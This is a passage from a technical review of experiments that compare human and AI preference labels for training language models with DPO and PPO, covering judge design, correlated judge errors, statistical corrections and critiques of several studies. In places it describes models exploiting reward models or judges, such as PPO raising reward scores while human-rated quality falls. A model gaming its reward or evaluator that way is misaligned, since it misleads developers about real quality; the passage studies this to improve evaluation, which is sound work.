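In a crossed design, every judge compares every pair of arms on the same prompts and responses. It needs at least one human arm, one AI arm and three kinds of judge: a model from the labeller's family, a model from an unrelated family, and people. If the labeller was GPT-4o, for example, the first judge could be a newer GPT model and the second a Claude or Gemini model. The experimenter should choose both models before seeing any results, because choosing afterwards makes it easy to get the preferred answer.

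No judge should know which model wrote which response. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports in its title that authorship labels can bias model judges in either direction. Human judges should not know either, because they may mark a model down for having learned from AI labels.

Suppose the three judges give the AI arm the following win rates on 1,000 prompts. The figures are invented, and a win rate above 50% favours the AI labels.

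| Judge | AI arm's win rate |
|---|---|
| Model from the labeller's family | 56% |
| Model from an unrelated family | 51% |
| Blinded people | 48% |

The AI arm falls from 56% to 51% when the judge comes from outside the labeller's family, so that part of its lead probably reflects taste it learned from its labels. This five-point drop is larger than the results of Li, Sun and colleagues suggest for DPO. The further drop to 48% with human readers suggests that both model judges share a taste that people lack. These readers judged the AI arm slightly worse than the human arm.

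The evidence for these three conclusions varies in strength. Because the judges saw the same responses, their verdicts can be compared prompt by prompt. If the two models agree on 80% of prompts and there are no ties, the 95% margin on the difference between their win rates is about 2.8 points, so the five-point fall is unlikely to be chance. If the unrelated model and people agree on 75%, the margin on their difference is about 3.1 points, so the three-point fall could be chance. The 48% win rate from people also has a margin of 3.1 points, so the two arms could be equal. An experimenter who had used only the first judge would have reported a clear win for AI labels, but with all three judges, the AI arm has no demonstrated advantage and may be up to about five points worse.

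The gap between people and the unrelated model could also arise because people missed mistakes that the model caught. In the Chatbot Arena data, people gave much less weight to severe errors than GPT-4-Turbo did. Checking the facts in the responses on which the two judges disagreed would help show whether the gap comes from preferences that models share or from human carelessness.

Other patterns would be easier to interpret. Win rates of 56%, 55% and 55% would mean that the AI arm was better by every available standard. Win rates of 56%, 56% and 50% would mean that both models had a preference that people did not share, and adding only a second model judge would have seemed to confirm a false result.

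With a single AI arm, the fall from 56% to 51% could also come from a difference between the two judges that is unrelated to training. A second AI arm, labelled by a model from the other judge's family, would test this. If leakage is the cause, each judge should favour the arm labelled by its own family.

A reward model trained on the human labels can serve as an extra judge if the experimenter reports it as biased towards the human arm. A result is most convincing when it goes against the judge's likely bias. If this reward model rates the AI arm higher, or the AI labeller rates the human arm higher, the judge's bias cannot easily explain the result.

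### Why two model judges count as less than two

When an unrelated second judge confirms the first, the natural conclusion is that the evidence has doubled. It has if the judges make their errors independently. If their errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ judges carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For two judges with a correlation of 0.5, this gives 1.33.

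Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on RewardBench, so the three together were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Each was wrong on roughly 8% of pairs. If their errors were independent, two of them would both be wrong on about 0.6% of pairs, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often, on close to 5% of pairs.

Studies differ on how much it helps to choose a second judge from another model family. In the data from Hossain and colleagues, the errors of frontier judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping, found correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Some of its configurations apparently differed only in their prompts, which would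 raise the within-family figure. With cross-family correlations of 0.42 and 0.34, two judges are equivalent to about 1.4 and 1.5 independent judges, respectively.

Adding more models soon stops helping. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, using three datasets and treating the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The nine models were worth 2.2 independent judges. If the average correlation between their errors stayed the same, adding more models could not raise that number above 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Human annotators on the same datasets were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, because their errors overlapped less.

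Adding more independent judges helps only if they are also accurate. Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier ones, which raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger group's majority vote was right on 91.5% of RewardBench pairs, against 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

Counting each prompt once matters even more with a panel of judges. Hossain and colleagues tested repeated samples of 100 pairs in two ways, first counting each of the ten judges' votes as a separate observation, then counting each pair as one observation. On one type of question, the difference was significant in 79% of samples with the first method and 52% with the second.

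These effective numbers understate the harm from a bias that the judges share. If every model judge overstates the AI arm's win rate by four points, using ten of them will still give a win rate that is four points too high.

### Correcting a cheap judge with a small human sample

People can measure that common bias without judging every prompt. Suppose a model judge gives the AI arm a 56% win rate on 3,000 prompts. People then judge a random 300 of them. On those 300, the AI arm wins 49% with people as judges and 55% with the model. The model is six points too generous there, so the corrected estimate for all 3,000 prompts is

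$$56\% + (49\% - 55\%) = 50\%$$

Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. The human verdicts set the level of the estimate, and the model's verdicts show whether the 300 prompts happened to be easier or harder for the AI arm than the full set.

Almost all the uncertainty comes from the small human sample. Let $h$ be the human score on a prompt and $m$ the model's, each 1 if the AI arm wins and 0 if it loses. The variance of the corrected win rate is

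$$\operatorname{Var} = \operatorname{Var}(h-m)\left(\frac{1}{300}-\frac{1}{3000}\right) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(h)}{3000}$$

If people and the model agree on 75% of prompts, $\operatorname{Var}(h-m)$ is about 0.246 and $\operatorname{Var}(h)$ is 0.25. This gives a standard error of 2.9 points and a 95% interval of about 44% to 56%. The human verdicts alone would give 49% with a margin of 5.7 points, so the 3,000 model verdicts add almost no precision.

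A better version uses only part of the model's information when the model is unreliable. It starts from the human figure and adds a fraction $\lambda$ of the difference between the model's two win rates:

$$W = 49\% + \lambda\,(56\% - 55\%)$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the full correction again. The best $\lambda$ near an even split is the correlation between human and model scores, which is twice the agreement rate minus one. At 75% agreement, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the estimate is 49.5%.

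| Agreement between people and the model | Margin, 300 human verdicts alone | Margin, full correction | Margin, best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5.7 points | 6.1 points | 5.2 points |
| 75% | 5.7 points | 5.6 points | 5.0 points |
| 85% | 5.7 points | 4.5 points | 4.2 points |
| 90% | 5.7 points | 3.8 points | 3.7 points |

When Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO, GPT-4 reached at most 70% agreement. At that level, the full correction is worse than ignoring the model. With the best $\lambda$, the 3,000 model verdicts are worth about 90 extra human verdicts at 75% agreement and about 410 at 90%.

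A narrower interval therefore needs more human verdicts. At 75% agreement, a 3-point margin takes about 880 with the best $\lambda$, compared with about 1,070 without the model judge. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that no such correction can cut the human data needed by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. That limit may not apply to a frontier model judging the small models in the two arms, but it would need to agree with people far more than 75% of the time to save many human verdicts.

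The correction is valid only if the 300 prompts are a random sample. Having people judge the prompts on which two model judges disagreed would be a good way to study those judges, but it would give a misleading correction. The experimenter also needs a new human sample for each comparison, because a judge that scores one AI arm six points too high may score another accurately. If there are five pairs of training runs, the experimenter should allocate 60 of the 300 human verdicts to each pair.

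Calibration on a held-out sample also worked best when Li, Sun and colleagues tried to reduce leakage in GPT-4's verdicts. Using human judgements as the standard, they measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose a related model's response than wrongly rejected one. Calibration reduced the difference from 17.8 to 7.3. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step reduced it only to 15.6, and a prompt aimed at the bias did not reduce it at all.

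### When people are needed, and which people

A model judge is enough for choosing beta, checking that a reversed-label run does worse, and finding gaps much larger than the judge's likely bias. Human judges are needed to support a claim that readers like the two arms equally or prefer one by a few points. They are also needed when the AI arm's lead shrinks with an unrelated judge, or when the disputed training pairs mostly concern tone, length or format.

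The judges should not be the people who labelled the training pairs. The human arm learned those people's habits, so they would favour it for the same reason that the AI labeller favours the AI arm. The experimenters should not judge either, since they may recognise an arm's style even when the arms' names are hidden.

The best judges are people like those who will use the model. The volunteers in Rafailov and colleagues' human study were students, recent graduates and visitors at Stanford, mainly from computer science, and their preferences in summaries may not be typical. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) gives some idea of how much the choice of judges matters. Its 23,404 participants, from the US and UK, each talked with two anonymous models at once and then chose between them. On average, a model's rank among the 28 models tested differed by 2.8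 places between an age group and the whole sample, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those aged 55 and over.

Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, the company that recruited the participants, so they have an interest in showing that careful recruitment matters. Still, an experimenter can easily record judges' ages and check whether the label gap changes with age. Their data also support asking for an overall winner, which produced ties in only 10% of comparisons, compared with 65% for asking which model did better on trust, ethics and safety.

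For a fixed number of human verdicts, it is usually better to have one person judge each prompt and use more prompts. Suppose two people agree 65% of the time and the arms are nearly equal. With 900 verdicts, the margin of error is about 3.3 points if one person judges each of 900 prompts, and about 4.1 if three people judge each of 300. It is still worth having a second person judge about 100 of the prompts, because this shows how often people agree and so how much agreement to expect from a model.

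Having three people judge each prompt makes sense when good test prompts are scarce or each verdict matters in itself, as in a safety review. To estimate a win rate, the experimenter should average the three verdicts, because a majority vote overstates agreement, as it does in training labels. The experimenter should also spread the work over many people, because 25 verdicts from one person all reflect that person's taste.

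### Tests with checkable answers

For tasks with checkable answers, such as sums, code that must pass tests, or questions with a known answer, a program that checks the answer is a better judge than a person or a language model. It has no preferences for the model in any arm to learn, and it can mark every test item at almost no cost. The leakage that Li, Sun and colleagues measured was smallest on mathematical questions, where a judge's preferences matter least.

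Model judges can miss even simple errors. In one example from Rafailov and colleagues, the prompt asked for 7 plus 2. The DPO model reached 9 and then rambled about an invented arithmetic method, while the dataset's preferred response was just "11". GPT-4, as the judge, chose "11" and called it accurate.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* found the same problem on a larger scale in online DPO when one judge supplied both the training labels and the win rates. When that judge was DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model, win rates were often above 90%, but accuracy on seven standard benchmarks could fall by more than 10%. The models had learned to score well with the judge while losing general ability. Running the same benchmarks on the models trained on human labels and those trained on AI labels takes little extra work and would reveal such a loss.

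These tests measure only part of what a model learns from labels. Qian's model became much more conversational on an automatic measure of style, while its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed within noise at about 49%. If models from two arms are equally accurate but explain their answers differently, the experimenter still needs to ask readers which explanation they prefer.

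## What can be learned from comparisons that used reinforcement learning or different data?

Few published studies meet all the conditions set out so far. Researchers began comparing human and AI labels in 2023, mostly with reinforcement learning. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois and colleagues trained models with PPO on labels from people and from language models. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) is a revised version of a similar comparison that Google first released in 2023.

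Two studies used DPO but did not replace human labels with AI labels on the same pairs. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, used no human labels. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared datasets that differed in their prompts and responses as well as their labels.

| Study | Did people and AI label the same pairs? | Training method | Judge |
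|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | Apparently | PPO | Crowd workers |
| Lee and colleagues | Yes | REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO | People |
| Sharma and colleagues | No human labels | DPO | The model that labelled the pairs |
| Ivison and colleagues | No | DPO, and PPO on five datasets | 11 benchmarks |

### Consistent AI labels and noisy ones

Dubois and colleagues wanted a cheap substitute for human labellers, so that researchers could develop a training method on AI labels and pay for human ones only at the end. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an open model from early 2023, on 10,000 example answers. The resulting SFT model then wrote pairs of responses to another 10,000 instructions. Sixteen crowd workers who had passed a qualification test labelled the pairs for about $3,000. Two kinds of simulated labeller also labelled them.

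The simpler simulator was GPT-4 with one prompt and a temperature of zero, which made its choices very consistent. The other was meant to reproduce the variability of human labels. It used 13 annotators, each with its own prompt, built from GPT-4, ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model called Davinci003. Two had instructions to prefer long or short answers. The simulator then flipped 25% of the labels at random.

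Before the flips, the pool matched the majority vote of three people on 65% of pairs, almost as often as another person did (66%). The flips would lower the pool's rate to about 57.5%, according to the formula for random errors.

After PPO training on each set of labels, crowd workers compared the models' answers with Davinci003's on the 805 AlpacaFarm test instructions.

| Labels used in training | Win rate against Davinci003 |
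|---|---|
| Human | 55% |
| GPT-4 with one prompt | 50% |
| Pool of 13 annotators with 25% flips | 43% |
| None (the SFT model) | 44% |

GPT-4's labels therefore gave a little over half of the improvement that human labels gave, and the noisy simulator's labels gave none.

The 25% flip rate did not reverse the majority preference, but when a preference was close, it made these 10,000 labels only about as informative as 2,500 clean ones. A reward model fitted to such labels makes more mistakes. PPO then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly, including those the reward model overrates.

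When Dubois and colleagues trained with human labels or the noisy simulator, the win rate rose at first, then fell while the reward model's scores kept rising. With GPT-4's labels, the win rate did not fall. To check the cause, they used a simpler method that samples many responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Drawing more samples kept helping when they flipped none or 17.5% of the labels, but eventually made results worse when they flipped 25% or 35%. The pool of 13 annotators without flips caused no such decline, so the random flips caused most of the decline.

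Noise cannot explain why human labels did best, because people were much less consistent than GPT-4. A single human label differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4. GPT-4 may have differed from people in systematic ways that outweighed the benefit of its consistency. Training on human labels may also have had an unfair advantage, because Dubois and colleagues describe one pool of crowd workers for both labelling and judging.

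The five-point gap is also uncertain. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the margin of error on the difference is 4.7 points if the errors are independent. Including the variation between training runs assumed earlier would raise the margin to about 6.3 points.

The noisy simulator's results are a clear example of how a judge with the same preferences as the labeller can overstate improvement. When the same 13 simulated annotators acted as judges, this time without flips, PPO on the noisy labels raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8%. Human judges found no improvement, giving the PPO model a win rate of 43% and the SFT model 44%.

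### Equal win rates on summaries and helpful dialogue

Lee and colleagues had a language model relabel pairs that people had already labelled, so the human and AI labels covered the same prompts and responses. They used 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries and more than 40,000 training pairs from each of the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF. The labeller, PaLM 2 Large from Google's main model family of 2023, processed every pair in both orders. They trained the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small.

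| Measure, with people as judges | SFT model | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate over the SFT model, summaries | – | 73% | 71% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, helpful dialogue | – | 64% | 63% |
| Share of responses rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

In head-to-head comparisons, models trained on AI labels beat those trained on human labels 50% of the time on summaries and 52% of the time on helpful dialogue. The difference in win rate was not statistically significant on either task, but the difference in harmlessness was.

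This is the strongest early evidence that AI labels can match human ones, but it does not show that the two kinds of label are equivalent. The human evaluations used about 2,000 test items in total, and three people rated each one. If a third of the items went to each task, the margin of error on a head-to-head win rate would be three or four percentage points. It would be wider if the 2,000 items also covered the paper's other experiments.

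Length accounts for much of the improvement over the SFT model but has little effect on the comparison between the arms. The SFT model's summaries averaged 132 characters, the human arm's 161 and the AI arm's 164. Adjusting for length lowered the win rates over the SFT model to 61% for the human arm and 59% for the AI arm. It also lowered the AI arm's head-to-head win rate from 50% to 47%. Since the two arms' summaries differed by only three characters on average, that fall probably reflects the imprecision of the adjustment as much as the summaries themselves. On helpful dialogue, both arms had an adjusted win rate of 61% over the SFT model and each won half of the head-to-head comparisons.

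The comparison was not fully controlled. A language model helped choose which saved version of each trained model to evaluate, which could slightly favour the models trained on AI labels. For summaries, the two reward models started from different versions of PaLM 2 Extra-Small, though Lee and colleagues' tests suggest this changed accuracy by only about one percentage point.

The harmlessness result needs more careful interpretation. PaLM 2 was instructed to judge which response was more harmful, which is close to what the evaluators later had to decide. The human labels came from the dataset in which Buyl and colleagues found many choices that went against written safety principles. A model that refuses every request would also have a perfect harmless rate, so the rate does not show which arm people would rather use.

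Lee and colleagues also show that a model can be worse at predicting human labels without writing worse responses. On held-out pairs of summaries, the reward model trained on AI labels predicted the human choice 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the one trained on human labels. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 67.8% and 76.0%. People still liked responses from the AI-label and human-label arms about equally.

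The wording of the AI labeller's prompt mattered more than whether the labels came from people or AI. For summaries, labels from a one-line prompt matched 76.1% of confident human choices. A prompt that gave detailed criteria and asked the labeller to reason first raised this to 78.0%. When people compared models trained on the two sets of labels, they chose the one trained on labels from the detailed prompt 59% of the time. A single measured gap between human and AI labels therefore doesn't apply to AI labels in general, because the same labeller with a poorer prompt would have produced a worse model.

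Combining the two sources did not help either. A model trained on both human and AI labels of summaries won 71% of comparisons with the SFT model, while a model trained on human labels alone won 74%. When the two were compared directly, the model trained on both won 48% of the time. Neither difference was significant. Lee and colleagues suggest that a mixture might do better with far more AI labels than human ones, or with AI labels first and human labels afterwards. They estimated that an AI label costs $0.06 and a human label $0.67, so the first suggestion would be affordable.

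### A strong labeller and a weak source of example answers

When training on AI labels improves an SFT model, the gain does not necessarily come from learning from preferences. In 2023, many open models were fine-tuned on answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained on preferences from GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues argued that the second stage might help mainly because it introduced a stronger model, rather than because preferences taught something that example answers could not.

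They tested this with one set of prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. They trained several base models, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek, in four ways.

| Source of example answers | Preference labels for DPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, all prompts | None | Starting point for comparison |
| GPT-3.5, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, the other 90% | Often more than ten points better than GPT-3.5 answers alone |
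| GPT-4, all prompts | None | As good as or better than GPT-3.5 answers with GPT-4 labels, for every base model |
| GPT-4, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, the other 90% | Little or no better than GPT-4 answers alone |

Llama 7B was the exception in the second row, where it gained much less. The pattern was similar when Claude replaced GPT-4.

GPT-4 also judged the models by comparing their answers, using the same prompt it had used to label the training pairs. That should have favoured the models trained on its labels, yet they did not come out ahead. However, GPT-4 would also tend to favour models fine-tuned on its own answers, and Li, Sun and colleagues later found that this second bias is much larger. The test may therefore have made GPT-4's example answers look better than they were, and human judges would have made it fairer.

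The pairs were also unusual because one response came from the model that had written the example answers and the other came from the SFT model. When GPT-4 wrote the example answers, it then chose between its own answer and a much smaller model's. Its labels probably added little to what DPO could have learned from knowing only which model wrote each answer.

Sharma and colleagues offer an explanation based on a toy problem with 100 possible responses. The stronger model's responses are around the 80th percentile in quality and the student's around the 40th. Any labeller, human or AI, can only choose among the responses in the dataset. Always picking the better of two student responses can improve the student, but hardly any of those responses are excellent, so copying the stronger model works better.

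The main danger in comparing human and AI labels is wrongly concluding that they are equally good. If supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on good example answers leaves little room for either kind of label to improve the model, the gap between the labels will be near zero, and only a comparison with the SFT model will show why.

Sharma and colleagues warn that human comparisons may still add a lot to human-written examples, because people find it easier to compare answers than to write them.

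They also swapped the preference pairs of two base models. Llama 7B had a win rate of 45.0% with pairs built from its own responses and 47.6% with pairs built from Mistral 7B's. Mistral 7B had a win rate of 71.1% with its own pairs and 68.5% with Llama's. The choice of base model changed the result by more than 20 points, so we can learn almost nothing about the labels by comparing a human-labelled run on one base model with an AI-labelled run on another.

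### Why a ranking of datasets cannot isolate the label

Ivison and colleagues used DPO to train the same model, Tülu 2 13B, on each of 14 preference datasets, and averaged its scores across six categories of benchmark. Tülu 2 13B is an open SFT model built on Llama 2, and it scored 56.8 before DPO. Training on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had labelled, gave the best score, 61.0. The average was 58.6 for the six datasets they class as synthetic, compared with 55.9 for the six they class as human.

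Much of that 2.7-point difference comes from the two datasets of Chatbot Arena votes. Without them, the human average rises to 57.3. Training on these votes lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with one dataset and 58.1 with the other, because the users often preferred responses that the safety tests penalise. But the votes improved instruction following more than any synthetic dataset except UltraFeedback did.

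The prompts also affect the results. When Ivison and colleagues trained on GPT-4-labelled subsets of UltraFeedback with prompts from different sources, the average score ranged from 56.7 to 58.9. A difference of about two points can therefore arise without changing the labeller.

The number of pairs may explain even more of UltraFeedback's lead. The full dataset has 60,908 pairs. Three subsets of 10,000 prompts each, with responses from strong, middling or weak models, gave scores of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5. HelpSteer, a human-labelled dataset with 9,270 pairs, gave 58.0. At about the same size, the human-labelled data did as well as the AI-labelled data. However, HH-RLHF has 158,530 pairs and gave only 58.1, so size is not the whole explanation.

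Even the division into human and synthetic datasets is imprecise. The "human" group includes PRM800k, a set of maths problems from which Ivison and colleagues took one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, so those labels were effectively based on correctness rather than anyone's preference.

AlpacaFarm's public data come closest to a fair comparison. DPO gave an average score of 56.2 with the human labels and 56.9 with the GPT-4 labels. But the GPT-4 set has 19,465 pairs and the human set has 9,686, so the number of labels changed along with the labeller. This difference in size also leaves some doubt about whether the original PPO runs used exactly the same pairs. Neither set moved the model far from its starting score of 56.8, perhaps because a weaker 7B model had written the responses.

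The benchmarks may also have favoured some labellers over others. AlpacaEval, which contributes to the instruction-following score, uses a GPT-4 model as judge, and this may favour models trained on GPT-4's labels. The ranking in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* can help a developer choose among these datasets, but it cannot show whether relabelling HH-RLHF with GPT-4 would help.

### Do results with PPO carry over to DPO?

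In theory, results from comparisons that used reinforcement learning should carry over exactly to DPO. Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from the same objective that PPO, a reinforcement learning method, optimises. With unlimited labels covering every possible response, both methods would produce the same model from the same labels, so the performance gap between human and AI labels would not depend on the method.

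Real datasets cover very few of the possible responses. PPO learns from the reward model's scores on new responses, including responses to prompts that nobody has labelled. Dubois and colleagues set aside 20,000 of these unlabelled prompts, twice the number with preference labels. DPO trains only on the fixed pairs, so its effect on any other response depends on how the language model generalises.

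Ivison and colleagues trained models with DPO and PPO on five datasets. For each dataset, both methods used the same pairs and the same SFT model. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Average score, DPO | Average score, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | AI | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| Nectar | AI | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| StackExchange | Votes on a website | 56.7 | 57.3 |
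| Chatbot Arena (2023) | People | 54.7 | 55.9 |

The datasets rank in the same order with DPO and PPO, and the best is 6.3 points above the worst with each method. A large difference between datasets therefore seems likely to remain after a change from PPO to DPO. The gap between human and AI labels on identical pairs is probably much smaller than 6.3 points. The order of the datasets is also less stable for individual skills. On reasoning, the model trained on HH-RLHF was 1.8 points ahead of the one trained on Nectar with DPO, but 2.6 points behind with PPO. On safety, the Chatbot Arena model trailed the UltraFeedback model by 24.6 points with DPO and by 12.4 with PPO.

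Random labelling errors are one reason to expect the size of the label gap to differ between PPO and DPO. In AlpacaFarm, noisy labels hurt PPO because it kept finding responses that the reward model overrated. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit in this way, although it can memorise mislabelled pairs. The consistency of GPT-4's labels may therefore have helped PPO more than it would help DPO.

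A systematic bias could also affect PPO and DPO differently. If a reward model gives longer answers higher scores, PPO can keep raising the score by making answers longer than any in the training data. DPO learns the same bias from the recorded pairs, but no reward model scores its new answers during training and pushes them to be longer still.

Dubois and colleagues trained one model with DPO on the noisy simulator's labels. Its win rate was 46.8%, the same as PPO's. But that win rate came from the simulated annotators, whose judgements had shown an improvement for PPO that people did not see, and there was no DPO run on human labels to compare it with.

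How a labeller's preferences reach the model can matter more than whether the labeller is a human or an AI. Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 Extra-Small to label summaries. With a reward model trained on those labels, the resulting model won 68% of comparisons with the SFT model. When the labeller instead scored each new response directly during training, the win rate was 74%. That six-point difference is larger than any they found between human and AI labels on summaries or helpful dialogue.

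Their AI labels were probabilities, such as 60% for one summary and 40% for the other, averaged over both presentation orders. PaLM 2 Extra-Small chose the same position in both orders for 56% of pairs, and averaging would have moved many of those labels towards an even split. The reward model could then learn little from them, which may be why such a biased labeller still produced a useful model. Ordinary DPO would discard the probabilities because it needs a definite choice, so a 51–49 label would count as much as a 99–1 label. Conservative DPO could keep them if each pair had its own mixing share instead of one share for the whole dataset.

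## Where has DPO on AI labels matched or beaten DPO on human labels?

Two studies trained models with DPO on human and AI labels of the same preference pairs and reported that the AI-label arm did better. Neither is strong evidence that AI labels are better, and both results fit rough equality at least as well. In the first study, from 2024, random labels produced a larger gap than the real ones. In the second, from 2025, the AI labeller had learned from human labels, and the two arms started from different SFT models.

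### GPT-4-Turbo's labels and Chatbot Arena votes

Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024), in *The Paradox of Preference*, used the 5,240 Chatbot Arena pairs from Li, Zhou and colleagues, which have both users' votes and GPT-4-Turbo's choices. They trained Zephyr-7B, an open chat model built on Mistral 7B, on each set of labels. GPT-4 then scored the models' answers from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a test of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. Zephyr-7B scored 6.753 before this training.

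| Training method | AI arm (GPT-4-Turbo labels) | Human arm |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.994 | 6.722 |
| IPO | 5.125 | 5.484 |

With DPO, the model trained on AI labels scored 0.27 higher than the one trained on human labels, which ended slightly below its starting score. With IPO, the model trained on human labels scored 0.36 higher. IPO pushes the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses towards a fixed target, whereas DPO keeps rewarding a larger difference. Both IPO models scored more than a point below the starting model, so that comparison mainly shows that training on human labels lowered the score less.

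GPT-4's judgements might be biased towards a model trained on GPT-4-Turbo's labels. To check this, Devanathan and colleagues had three in-house annotators compare the two DPO models' answers on all 160 items, with the models' names hidden. By majority vote, the model trained on AI labels won 63 comparisons, lost 46 and tied 51. The reported win rates, 39.4% and 28.8%, count ties as wins for neither model. If each tie counts as half a win, the AI-label model's win rate is 55.3%, with a 95% interval from 49% to 62%.

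If each of the 109 decisive comparisons were a fair coin flip, a split at least as uneven as 63 to 46 would occur about 13% of the time ($p \approx 0.13$). This calculation treats the comparisons as independent, but they come from only 80 conversations. If both turns of a conversation always went the same way, the probability would more than double. The AI arm also appears to have been "model 1" in every comparison, so any preference for the first answer would have helped it.

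The GPT-4 marks do not settle the comparison either. The paper does not report how much they varied between items. If the difference between the two models' marks had a standard deviation of 2 points across items, the margin of error on the average difference would be 0.31 points, which is larger than the gap.

In one of the paper's examples, both models had to add $100, $90 and $90, and both answered $270 instead of $280. GPT-4 scored the answer from the model trained on AI labels 6 and the answer from the model trained on human labels 4.

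### The gap remains when the labels are random

Devanathan and colleagues also flipped some of the labels in each training set to test how robust DPO is to label errors. These runs include a random-label control for each arm.

| Share of labels flipped | AI arm | Human arm | AI arm's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.994 | 6.722 | 0.272 |
| 5% | 6.956 | 6.759 | 0.197 |
| 25% | 7.013 | 6.731 | 0.282 |
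| 50% | 7.081 | 6.703 | 0.378 |
| 75% | 6.984 | 6.584 | 0.400 |

When half of the labels were flipped at random, neither training set contained any information about what people or GPT-4-Turbo preferred, so the labeller cannot explain a gap between the arms. The arms still differed by 0.378, more than with the real labels. When 75% of the labels were flipped, most labels in the AI arm favoured the response that GPT-4-Turbo had rejected, yet that arm scored 6.984, only 0.010 less than with GPT-4-Turbo's actual choices.

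The same training method and benchmark can detect bad labels when there are enough of them. On UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 pairs, flipping half of the labels lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.225 to 6.403, and flipping three quarters lowered it to 5.928. On the Chatbot Arena pairs, the training loss fell from its usual starting value of 0.693 to 0.018 with AI labels and 0.031 with human labels. Apparently, both models memorised most of their labels but learned little from them that affected their MT-Bench answers.

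The AI arm's lead was also similar at all five flip rates. That could be chance, but a training difference unrelated to the labels would produce the same pattern. The appendix lists the same optimiser, batch size and beta (0.1) for all runs, but gives training length only as "two to three epochs" (passes through the data), so one arm may have trained for longer. It describes the results as the mean of four runs, which could be four trained models or four rounds of judging the same model.

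The paper does not identify the version of Zephyr-7B either. One released version had already been trained on UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels, so it would not have been a neutral starting point. But Zephyr-7B gained almost half a point from UltraFeedback in this study, which suggests that the version used had not been trained on those labels.

The lead was less stable with smaller training sets. With 75% of the pairs, the AI arm led by 0.21, but the human arm led by 0.02 with half of the pairs and by 0.03 with a quarter.

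### Tuning beta in one arm

Devanathan and colleagues then tried 11 values of beta, from 0.001 to 0.9, for DPO on the human labels. The best value, 0.00625, raised the human arm's score from 6.722 to 7.184, above the AI arm's 6.994. They did not tune beta for the AI arm, citing the cost. One run cost $140 to $190, so trying the same 11 values on the AI labels would have cost about $2,000.

The tuned score is probably a little too high. The Chatbot Arena data had no validation set, so MT-Bench seems to have been used both to choose beta and to report the result, and the best of 11 noisy scores is partly luck. But the tuned beta also beat the original beta when DPO used fewer of the human-labelled pairs. It scored 7.038 against 6.544 with 75% of the pairs, 7.181 against 6.897 with 50%, and 6.959 against 6.819 with 25%. The appendix describes no separate search for these smaller sets, so luck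 in choosing beta is a less likely explanation there.

The study's main claim, that DPO on AI labels outperforms DPO on human labels, therefore holds only at a beta of 0.1, and even there the labels may not be the cause. The study also does not show that the human labels were better, because DPO on AI labels might have gained just as much from tuning.

### A labeller with 125 million parameters

Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, tested whether a very small model could do most of the labelling. They split about 100,000 pairs from HH-RLHF in half and trained OPT-125M, a 2022 model with 125 million parameters, on the human labels for the first half. OPT-125M then labelled the second half by choosing the response in each pair with the higher implicit reward. Tao and Li used DPO to train larger student models on the second half, with either OPT-125M's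 labels or the original human ones. They ran a similar experiment on TL;DR, with 46,000 pairs in each half.

The main evaluation used a "gold" reward model, whose scores are a proxy for human opinion. The table shows each student's average score on test prompts.

| Student model | HH-RLHF, AI arm | HH-RLHF, human arm | TL;DR, AI arm | TL;DR, human arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 4.84 | 4.63 | 3.29 | 2.71 |
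| OPT-2.7B | 5.59 | 5.39 | 3.76 | 3.45 |
| OPT-6.7B | 6.65 | 6.19 | 4.03 | 3.83 |
| OPT-13B | 6.91 | 6.69 | 4.42 | 4.17 |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.52 | 8.20 | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | 7.90 | 7.19 | – | – |
| Gemma 7B | 7.49 | 7.28 | – | – |

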